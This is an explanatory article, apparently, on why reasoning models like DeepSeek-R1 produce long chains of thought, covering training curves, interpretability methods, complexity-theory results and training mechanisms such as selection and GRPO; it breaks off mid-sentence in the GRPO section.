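# Why reasoning models write long chains of thought, and what is known of the mechanisms

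## Long chains of thought and what there is to explain

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought or trace, before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to many thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Much of it reads like rough notes, with a first try, a check, a change of plan, and the same check again.

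OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first prominent model of this kind, but OpenAI released neither its chains nor its training recipe (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar strength. Anyone can download its weights and read its chains. The peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature that September. Nearly all the evidence about how reasoning models work internally comes from R1 and other open-weight models. The leading laboratories do not publish raw chains, so it is uncertain how well these findings apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

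Ordinary chat models also show some working, but Marjanović and colleagues observe that they usually follow a single approach and do not try another if it fails. A reasoning model tries several approaches and tests them before settling on one. It also writes much more. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking and solved 61.8%, according to the supplement to the Nature paper. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from OpenAI, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. The length of R1's thinking also varies with the question, from fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest competition problems. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, measured averages of about 6,000 tokens for R1 and between 7,000 and 22,000 for o1, depending on o1's effort setting.

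### One token at a time

A language model produces one token of text on each pass through a fixed stack of layers. According to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model related to R1, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers, called activations, per token at each layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to a running sum, the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. Inside a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a further block transforms the result. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text.

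Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe the same loop as a decision process. The state s<sub>t</sub> is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The model picks the next token o<sub>t</sub>, and the new state is s<sub>t</sub> with o<sub>t</sub> added to the end. The loop stops when the model produces an end token or reaches its token limit.

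This procedure doesn't fix the chain's length in advance, though the activations may carry some estimate of it. A chain reaches 9,000 tokens because the model generated some other token 9,000 times in a row instead of the one that closes the chain. If the chance of closing were the same after every token, R1's average length of 8,793 tokens would imply a chance of about 0.011% each time. In real models the chance varies widely, and much of what needs explaining is where in a chain it rises and what raises it.

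### From base model to reasoning model

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text by minimising −Σ log P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t and x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything before it. This produces a base model, which continues text and has had no training to reason or to follow instructions. Developers can turn a base model into a reasoning model in two ways, and many combine them.

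One route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a question several times, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it for the rest. The model is given no worked solutions to imitate. Scoring can go wrong even in mathematics. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes a checker that compares strings of characters and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), which is the same number.

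The other route is distillation, which is supervised training of one model on chains that another has written. DeepSeek trained six smaller models this way on 800,000 samples from R1, with two or three passes over the data and no reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, according to the supplement. A distilled model writes long chains because its teacher did, without being rewarded for right answers during that training.

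R1's training used both routes. According to Marjanović and colleagues, it began with supervised training on a starter set of chains, followed by reinforcement learning. Training then restarted from the base model, using about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, followed by another round of reinforcement learning. Part of the starter set was filtered and corrected output from an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had come to write long chains through reinforcement learning alone.

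### The length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek prompted the model to give its reasoning first and then its answer. Nothing in the prompt or the reward concerned length, checking or reconsidering.

Guo and colleagues report that average response length still rose steadily throughout training, up to chains of hundreds to thousands of tokens. Over the same run, the share of single attempts that were right on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The gains came mostly on hard problems. In MATH, a standard collection with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from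 about 55% to 90%.

In DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues report 10,400 training steps, with responses capped at 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200 and at 65,536 afterwards. Length and accuracy both jumped when the engineers raised the cap. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is a little too strong, because part of the final length followed from the decision to raise the cap. That decision does not explain the rise over the first 8,200 steps.

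An intermediate version of R1-Zero, partway through solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues link this episode to a sudden increase in the word "wait", which they take to mark a distinct change in the model's reasoning. They write that it was an aha moment for them too, letting them "witness the power and beauty of RL". This comment remained in the Nature version, although Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that peer reviewers got the team to tone down its anthropomorphic language.

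The supplement gives the numbers behind the claim. Three people listed ten reflective words ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate", "check"), and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Responses grew longer over training, so some of the rise may just reflect their length. The spike in "wait" also occurred near the step where the length cap doubled, and the published curves are not enough to tell whether the doubling caused it.

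It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which R1-Zero started, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the pre-training text contained a large amount of reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models. Liu and colleagues also found that reflection in R1-Zero's responses was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy, and they trace some of the growth in length to a flaw in the training formula that favours long wrong answers. Responses did get longer during training, but the model learning that longer thinking helps is only one of several explanations.

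Outsiders cannot simply rerun the experiment. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reported that DeepSeek had withheld the training data and configurations. Later versions of the DeepSeek paper included many of the settings, and DeepSeek has released samples of the data.

### A small puzzle with every behaviour in it

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target from a handful of numbers. Take the target 65 and the numbers 19, 36, 55 and 7, with the rule that each must appear exactly once. An invented trace might go like this:

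| Line of the chain | Label |
|---|---|
| 55 + 36 − 19 + 7 = 79. | Attempt: a first candidate |
| That is 14 too many. | Verification: a test of 79 against the target, which 79 fails |
| Go back to 55 + 36 − 19 = 72 and subtract the 7 instead. | Backtracking: a return to an earlier point |
| 72 − 7 = 65. | Self-correction: a right result replaces a wrong one, without outside help |
| 19, 36, 55 and 7 each appear once. | Confirming check: a verification that the candidate passes |

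Changing +7 to −7 lowers the total by 14, so the repair works at once. "Reflection" is a loose term for any text that reconsiders earlier text, whether or not the result changes. It applies to the second, third and fifth lines.

In real chains, one of these behaviours often occurs without the others. A model may notice that 79 is wrong, start over and end on 81, which is also wrong. That is verification and backtracking without self-correction. Or it may reach 65 and then check it six times. Marjanović and colleagues find similar repetition in R1, which often returns to ways of setting up the problem that it has already considered. They call this rumination. R1-Zero's "aha moment" is reflection and backtracking, but the passage that Guo and colleagues printed stops before an answer, so we can't tell from it whether the moment was also a self-correction.

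### Three questions under one heading

"Why do reasoning models think for so long?" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

- Why does training lengthen chains? In the puzzle: why did training make the model more likely to go on after 79 than to hand in 79? The answer lies in the rewards, the update formula and the text that the model learned to imitate.
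- What does length do for the answer? Would the same model have given 65 if it had been forced to answer after the first line?
- What in the network produces each behaviour? Something in the activations at "79" makes a comparison with 65 the likely next thing to write. What is it, and does it also set off the return to 72?

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) gives an example. After failing to get R1-style reasoning from instruction-tuned models, the researchers rewarded longer responses directly. Responses grew substantially because of this reward, but benchmark accuracy barely changed. These were small models on visual tasks, so the result is weak evidence about how R1 uses its tokens. But it does show that an increase in response length isn't, by itself, evidence that the extra length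 is useful.

A model can also use more tokens by making separate attempts instead of writing a longer chain. When DeepSeek took a majority vote over 64 such attempts by GPT-4o on AIME 2024, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The team's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another. That is plausible, though GPT-4o and R1 differ in many ways besides chain length.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that base models already have a direction in their activations connected with backtracking. Even if this is right, such evidence about mechanism would not explain why training makes the model backtrack more often, or show whether the extra backtracking helps.

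### How researchers study a chain

The easiest method is to count behaviours in the text, either with a word list or by having another language model label each passage. Counting shows how often a behaviour appears and how that changes over training, but not whether it affects the answer. Word lists are also crude. DeepSeek's ten words would miss the failed verification, the backtrack and the self-correction in the Countdown trace above, and one of the ten, "but", often appears when the model isn't reconsidering anything.

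A more direct test is to cut the chain partway and make the model answer at once. If the forced answer after "79" is already 65, the model did not need to write out the correction to produce the right number. If the forced answer is 79, something later in the chain mattered, though the cut alone doesn't show whether it was the content of the later lines or just the additional passes through the network. The model has also rarely had to answer mid-chain during training, so a bad forced answer may partly reflect the unfamiliar situation.

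Resampling measures how much a single sentence affects the final answer. The researcher removes a sentence, such as "That is 14 too many", has the model continue many times from that point, and compares the distribution of final answers with the distribution when the sentence is kept. A clear difference means that the sentence influenced the outcome. According to Hu and colleagues, studies of this kind find that the most influential sentences are among those that make a plan or deal with uncertainty. The method tends to underrate sentences that the model can easily replace. If most of the new continuations compare 79 with 65 in other words, the original sentence looks unimportant even though the comparison was essential.

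The remaining methods examine the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one token and one layer, w and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. A probe trained on many puzzles might predict quite well from the activations at the token "79" whether the candidate is right. That would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. For example, the same activations very likely also encode that 79 is odd, though nothing in the chain depends on that. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful enough classifier could do the subtraction itself.

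Steering tests whether changing a model's activations along a direction v changes its behaviour. The researcher often finds v by subtracting average activations at ordinary points from average activations just before a backtrack, then adds it during generation, so that h becomes h + αv. If the model backtracks more as α grows, the direction can cause backtracking. It is less clear whether the model relies on that direction without steering, because a large α can move the activations to values they never normally reach. Hu and colleagues describe work in which steering took effect only after the model had finished setting up the problem, and in which steering too strongly made it revert to its original behaviour.

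The opposite approach is to switch off a component, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many texts, and see which behaviour disappears. If the model no longer makes corrections after failed checks but can still do ordinary arithmetic, the head was probably needed for the correction. If everything gets worse, the experiment shows only that the head does something. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the head isn't involved, because another head can sometimes take over its work, and the 8-billion-parameter model above has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers).

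## More tokens as more steps of computation

One explanation for long chains is that a model gets more computation by writing, and in particular more steps that build on each other. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single pass through the network has a fixed depth. A 32-layer model applies 32 layers to 1 + 1 and 32 layers to a competition problem.
2. Some problems need a number of dependent steps that grows with the size of the problem. A step is dependent if it can't start until an earlier step has finished.
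3. Each token that the model writes becomes input to the next pass.
4. A model that writes more tokens can therefore carry out more dependent steps before it answers.

Attention lets each layer read earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it computed for them. If a result first appears at layer 30, the first 30 layers can't use it at any later token. The model can get around this by writing the result down, because the next pass takes in the written token at layer 1. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe the effect as a deeper network whose depth is proportional to the length of the chain. In a 32-layer model, 1,000 written tokens allow a path of up to 32,000 layers. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a model may need several tokens to write down one intermediate result.

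Whether the second premise holds is a mathematical question, and intuition is a poor guide to it. A circuit can add up a list of numbers in a fixed number of parallel layers, however long the list gets, even though adding a thousand numbers seems to require a thousand dependent steps.

### Five objects in a row

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use a problem for which nobody knows such a trick. Five objects stand in a row, and the model reads a list of rearrangements. The rearrangement (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) puts the object from fifth place into first place, the object from first place into second, and so on. In symbols, the rearrangement π turns a row σ into (σ<sub>π1</sub>, σ<sub>π2</sub>, σ<sub>π3</sub>, σ<sub>π4</sub>, σ<sub>π5</sub>). The model has to work out the final row. A chain for a list of four might look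 like this:

| Rearrangement read | Row written |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| (2, 3, 1, 5, 4) | 2 3 1 5 4 |
| (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) | 4 2 3 1 5 |
| (1, 3, 2, 5, 4) | 4 3 2 5 1 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3, 5) | 3 4 5 2 1 |

Each row takes five lookups in the row above it, even if the list has 4,000 entries. A model that answers immediately has to process the whole list within its layers.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on this problem from scratch. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the intermediate rows as a chain, the models learned the task well. A chain also gives a model more to learn from during training, so as a control, the researchers trained models to predict the same rows without feeding them back in as input. Those models did not solve the task well, which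 suggests that the gain came from feeding the rows back and not just from the extra training signal.

A circuit can shorten this computation by combining adjacent pairs of rearrangements at the same time, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. A list of 1,000 rearrangements takes ten rounds. The number of dependent steps still grows with the length of the list, but only logarithmically.

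### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input. Three of its classes matter here:

- TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially, and a gate can take any number of inputs and test, for example, whether most of them are 1. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC<sup>0</sup>.
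- NC<sup>1</sup> allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. The five-object problem is in NC<sup>1</sup>, by the pairing method above.
- P contains everything that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. The theorems below assume that all three differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The five-object problem matters because David Barrington showed in a 1986 paper that any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be turned into a list of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth circuit that solved the five-object problem at every length would therefore solve everything in NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two smaller classes would be the same.

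Feng and colleagues study how transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions with brackets. They use arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token, and assume that the numbers inside the network have a precision of about log n bits for an input of length n. They prove that if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, then for any fixed depth and any width that grows polynomially with the input length, there is some length at which no transformer of that size can give the answer directly. But a transformer with five layers and a constant width can handle every length if it writes out the working one operation at a time. They prove the same for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough.

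Li and colleagues give a more general construction, in which each written token is the output of one logic gate. The network looks up the next gate's two inputs among the tokens so far, computes the gate's output, and writes it as the next token. In this way, a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. The theorem allows a different network for every input length, whereas in practice one model has to handle all lengths.

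How much a chain buys depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work this out for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide in one reading of the input, including the five-object problem |
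| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |

For the logarithmic chains in the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where the extra tokens help. The reason Li and colleagues give is that there are only polynomially many possible chains of that length, so a parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one.

To prove what a transformer can do, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight evenly over a chosen set of tokens and ignores the rest. They also bar a token from attending to itself and slightly generalise the usual normalisation step. Their proofs of what a transformer cannot do don't need these assumptions, though they still assume logarithmic precision. The picture has been stable since then. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, places essentially all known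 results for transformers without a chain inside TC<sup>0</sup> and cites work that derives the minimum chain length for particular problems.

These results are weaker evidence about R1 than they may appear. They show that suitable weights exist, but a training run may never find them. They also concern inputs that grow without limit. A 32-layer network may well be able to carry out the ten rounds that 1,000 rearrangements require in a single pass, so the theorems don't prove that any particular competition problem needs more than one.

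*Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides some experimental evidence on this gap. Its experiments used small models trained on synthetic school mathematics, with similar parameter counts but between 4 and 20 layers. Before writing a solution, a model has to work out which quantities it will need, and quantities further from the question seemed to require more layers. When the researchers added this planning to the written text, the models needed fewer layers. So at least in small models, written steps can substitute for layers at sizes that occur in practice.

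### Layers used per token

Reasoning models might also get better answers by computing more deeply at each token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested this by comparing models distilled from R1 with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, at four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Effective depth is roughly the number of layers a network uses to build up new information before it only refines what is there. Hu and colleagues estimate it by comparing each layer's update with the residual stream after the update. In the first half of these networks, the two mostly point in opposing directions, so the layers are removing information. Around the middle this reverses, and later layers mainly strengthen what they receive. They take the layer where the reversal happens as the effective depth. They also decode each layer's activations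 as if that layer were the last, and check how early the predicted tokens resemble the final prediction.

Neither method showed the distilled models using more layers. In the 64-layer pair, the flip came at layer 42 for the distilled model and layer 46 for the base model on grade-school problems, and at layer 46 for both on AIME 2024. The estimates also barely changed between commonsense questions, grade-school problems and AIME. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), which introduced the methods, similarly reports that in other models, harder mathematics problems and questions that require linking more facts did not lead to deeper computation.

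Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains probably come from reasoning over longer sequences. That fits the serial-steps argument, but they inferred it by elimination. The same number of layers could be doing more useful work after training, and these measures would not detect that. The measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues admit. One version puts the effective depth of the smallest distilled model at layer 1 on grade-school problems, compared with layer 22 for its base model, which is hard to believe. All the reasoning models they compared were distilled, so the comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning changes how a network uses its depth.

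### Does length follow the steps a problem needs?

If a model can't use more layers for a harder token, it has to generate more tokens to solve a harder problem. The serial-steps argument therefore suggests that chains should get longer as problems require more dependent steps.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this in five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add up n numbers, decide whether n brackets nest properly, decide whether a string of n bits has an even number of ones, or return the item at a given position in a list of n. The size n ran from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size. Among correct answers, average length followed a power law:

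length ≈ A · (n/ñ)<sup>α</sup>

Here ñ is a mid-range problem size, about 120, and A is the length at that size. The exponent α ranged from 0.41 to 0.89, depending on the task, the model and the randomness setting. Doubling the problem size made the chain 1.3 to 1.9 times as long.

Longer problems get longer chains, at least in these models. But the chains grow more slowly than they would if each line handled one item (α = 1), which Laber and colleagues call "somewhat surprising". They attribute this to a model's ability to add several numbers within one pass without writing out each sum. This is compatible with the serial-steps argument, since a single pass can do a limited number of serial steps.

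The lookup task fits this explanation less well. Finding the item at position 73 of a list doesn't require a sequence of dependent steps, and attention is good at retrieving earlier text. Chains for this task still grew roughly with the square root of the list's length. At a length of about 120, the fitted chain length for the 70-billion-parameter model is around 4,400 tokens, while writing out the whole list once, with a number beside each item, should take several hundred. Addition and parity are also in TC<sup>0</sup>, so in theory a single pass could do them. The growth in chain length seems to follow the size of the problem more closely than the number of dependent steps it requires.

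Laber and colleagues also found no strong evidence that bigger models write less, though the 32-billion-parameter model solved much larger problems than the 1.5-billion one. If the chain made up for missing layers, the larger model should need fewer tokens, because it has 64 layers and the smaller one has 28. The lack of a clear trend is probably because all five models learned to write from R1's chains and took over its habits, whatever their depth. Laber and colleagues suggest another reason, that current training rewards correct answers but does not explicitly reward short ones.

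Outputs can also be longer on harder problems even if the extra length doesn't help. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that outputs get longer as problems get more logically complex when the right verdict is "true" or "false", and that accuracy falls sharply as outputs get longer. Hard problems produce both long outputs and wrong answers, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that length does harm, but it does make a long chain a frequent sign that the model is having difficulty.

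### Unfamiliar problems and very hard ones

According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Palod and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a trace often depends on how close a problem is to the training data rather than on how much computation it requires. Problems that require more computation are usually also further from the training data. Sorting a list of 500 numbers, for example, takes more work than sorting a list of 10, and the longer list is probably rarer in training text as well, so the results of Laber and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Problems that are easy but unfamiliar, or hard but familiar, could separate them. If Palod and colleagues are right, their finding weakens the claim that models write as much as the computation requires, but it does much less to weaken the claim that writing makes more computation possible.

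The best-known evidence against the prediction is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which found that models wrote more as problems became more complex, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, according to the survey by Hu and colleagues, they wrote less even though they had tokens left. A model that used tokens in proportion to the steps required would keep writing more. Laber and colleagues would have seen little of this decline because they measured the length of only correct answers.

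The Apple result is still in dispute. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls it wrong and attributes it to a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. This may be true, but the article gives no measurements to support it, and Bubeck says it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the Apple team found the limit of the step-following that models had learned in training. He thinks newer models have extended that limit unevenly, without necessarily learning the underlying algorithm. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, has published results similar to Apple's.

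A good retest would have to use puzzles too hard for the newer models and check whether their chains get shorter, because success on the original puzzles would fit both Bubeck's account and Kambhampati's. The closest recent evidence, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), covers models up to GPT-5.2 on formal logic. Accuracy dropped quickly as problems got bigger. Several models wrote extremely long wrong proofs for problems they couldn't solve, including one of 2,045 lines from Gemini 2.5. That doesn't look like giving up early, but these are the lengths of the submitted proofs, and the models' hidden chains could still have gotten shorter.

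### When written steps make answers worse

Even if a problem requires many steps, writing them out could do more harm than good. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) looked for such cases using 23 million logic statements, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof and then the verdict, and others to give the verdict directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

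The depth of a set of problems is how many steps a proof takes, and its breadth is how many different statements of a given size it contains. Writing proofs generally helped on the two broad and fairly shallow sets, especially in larger models. It hurt on the two narrow sets, most of all on the one based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two pigeons), where proofs can become exponentially long. On that set, the 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly beat the one that wrote proofs by as much as 50 percentage points.

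This is close to the reverse of what the serial-steps argument implies, since written steps should help most on the deepest problems. It is less strange for the other narrow set, where the task is only to check whether one formula appears inside another. One pass may be enough for that kind of lookup.

On the pigeonhole set, the models that wrote proofs tended to make fewer wrong classifications, but they often failed to finish, and a model that never reaches a verdict scores nothing. Tong and colleagues see a trade-off between better reasoning and the risks of very long outputs. The direct models may also have found some regularity that gives away the verdict without a proof. They only had to give the right verdict, and related work has found shortcuts of this kind.

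The models in this experiment learned by copying proofs from a fixed search procedure, and were then tested beyond the lengths they had seen. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practice at producing and ending its own chains, so the result can't be assumed to hold for R1 or its successors. Still, the experiment shows that the ability to take more steps can do more harm than good when the chain runs too long.

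The theorems leave out the possibility of error because every step in their constructions is exact. If each step instead had a 99.9% chance of being correct, and one error ruined the answer, a chain of 1,000 steps would succeed about 37% of the time. Laber and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly exponentially with problem size. Independent errors would produce this pattern, though other causes could too. Checking its work can help a model that makes errors.

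### The gap between a useful chain and a real one

The serial-steps argument is a good explanation of why a chain of thought can help, and why a longer one can sometimes do what a shorter one can't. It also explains why feeding intermediate results back in as input matters. A row of meaningless dots lets a network compute more in parallel, but it doesn't carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

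But the chains in the proofs are very different from R1's. The five-object chain has one row per rearrangement, and the arithmetic chain has one line per operation. Neither contains a "wait", a second method or a repeated check, and each stops as soon as it reaches the answer. Models trained on R1's output, by contrast, can write thousands of tokens to find one item in a list. The need for serial computation does not explain most of that text, so we can't use the length of R1's chains to measure how many steps it needed.

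## How training makes the chains longer

If R1 doesn't need most of its text for serial computation, something in training must explain why it writes so much. There are four main candidates. A model may copy the length of its training examples. Training may favor long attempts because they succeed more often. The formula that turns rewards into updates may treat long and short answers unequally. Useless text may persist because it happened to appear in successful attempts. All four can act in the same training run, and each can produce a rising length curve like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

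### Copying long examples

Imitation is the simplest cause of long chains. The next-token loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so if a quarter of the solutions to some kind of problem are long, a well-trained model will write a long solution about a quarter of the time. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, call this length calibration and observed it in small transformers trained from scratch.

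Distilled models are trained only on long examples. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary mathematics model of the same size. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens for the distilled model and 477 for the ordinary one. On AIME 2024, the averages were 7,462 and 779.

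Imitation explains why the models trained on R1's outputs write so much, but it mostly leaves unexplained why R1 does, and why R1-Zero did before it without such a teacher.

### Keeping the attempts that succeed

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a second cause, selection, in a task small enough to follow exactly. The model reads a string of bits and must output its parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A short solution gives only the answer, while a long one gives the parity after each bit, such as "odd, odd, even, odd" for 1 0 1 1.

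The long solution to parity is much easier to learn because each step combines the previous result with one new bit. The short solution has to use every bit at once, and changing any bit flips the answer. Researchers believe neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn the short solution.

In the main experiment, the strings had 50 bits and 25% of the training solutions were long. After more than ten million examples of next-token training, the model still did no better than guessing under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token), because it gave one-token answers. When sampling from its probabilities, the model wrote a correct long solution 25% of the time and guessed the other 75% of the time, for an accuracy of 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%.

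Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. After a small number of further samples, accuracy with greedy decoding rose from about 50% to 100%, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. They got this result with three reinforcement learning algorithms under most settings, and none of the rewards included a term for length.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for STaR, an algorithm that repeatedly trains a model on its own successful attempts. Let p be the share of attempts that are long. If long attempts are always right and short ones are right half the time, the successful attempts consist of p long ones and (1 − p)/2 short ones. After training on these, the new share of long attempts is

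p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

Starting from 10%, the share grows like this:

| Rounds of selection | Share of long attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |

Each round doubles the odds of a long attempt, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9.

Greedy decoding makes this gradual shift look sudden. A long solution starts with the parity of the first bit, and a short guess happens to be the same token half the time. If p is the share of all answers that are long, the long share of answers beginning with this token is 2p/(1 + p). Greedy decoding continues past the token only when that share exceeds one half, which happens when p is above 1/3. A model that starts at p = 10% would therefore give one-token answers for the first two rounds and 50-token answers from the third. So a jump in length during training doesn't have to mean that the model has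 just learned something new.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved these results for a simplified model built from linear predictors, trained with STaR and a reward that checks every step. The number of training rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the initial share of long solutions. Even when p is 1%, the share passes the one-third threshold after six rounds. The total amount of training stays polynomial in the number of bits unless long solutions are exponentially rare.

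This benefit differs from the one in the serial-steps argument. Parity doesn't require many layers, so the model's problem here is having too few examples to find the right weights. A chain can help by breaking a function that is hard to learn into steps that are easy to learn.

The result depends on the model first learning to write correct long solutions. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early in the parity experiment, answers could get longer without becoming accurate. In a second task, multiplying two numbers digit by digit, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from about 0% to 100% in some settings. But when the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the training solutions were long, the model failed to learn from the long ones in all three runs, so there were no correct long solutions to reinforce.

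Tsilivis and colleagues also tried a pre-trained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grade-school mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on data in which only 5% of the solutions included the working. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions, while its answers grew longer. After that, accuracy and length both kept rising, and the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that this later growth draws on pre-training, but didn't test this.

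### Longer attempts have to be better ones

In R1-Zero's training, long attempts were not always right, but selection can still favor them if they succeed more often than short ones. If long attempts succeed with probability a and short ones with probability b, each round of selection multiplies the odds of a long attempt by a/b. With a = 95% and b = 90%, the odds double in about 13 rounds. If short attempts succeed more often, selection makes chains shorter.

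Selection can also favour chains longer than any in the training data, if the model can put several attempts and checks into one chain. If each attempt at a Countdown puzzle has an independent 30% chance of success and the model always recognises a correct result, a chain with two attempts succeeds 51% of the time, one with three 66% and one with four 76%. Chains with more attempts are rewarded more often, so training makes them more common. The gain shrinks if the checks are unreliable or if the model keeps making the same mistake.

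Real models' wrong answers are usually longer than their right ones. On AIME 2024, Fatemi and colleagues found that the small distilled model's wrong answers averaged 14,269 tokens, nearly twice the average for its right ones. This may not contradict the explanation above, because hard questions could account for both the length and the errors, as with the logic problems in the previous section. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, compares attempts at the same question, so selection depends on how right and wrong answers differ within a question.

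### Dividing by length

The third possible cause is in the training formula. For each question, GRPO (short for Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of G attempts and scores them. It then adjusts the model to increase

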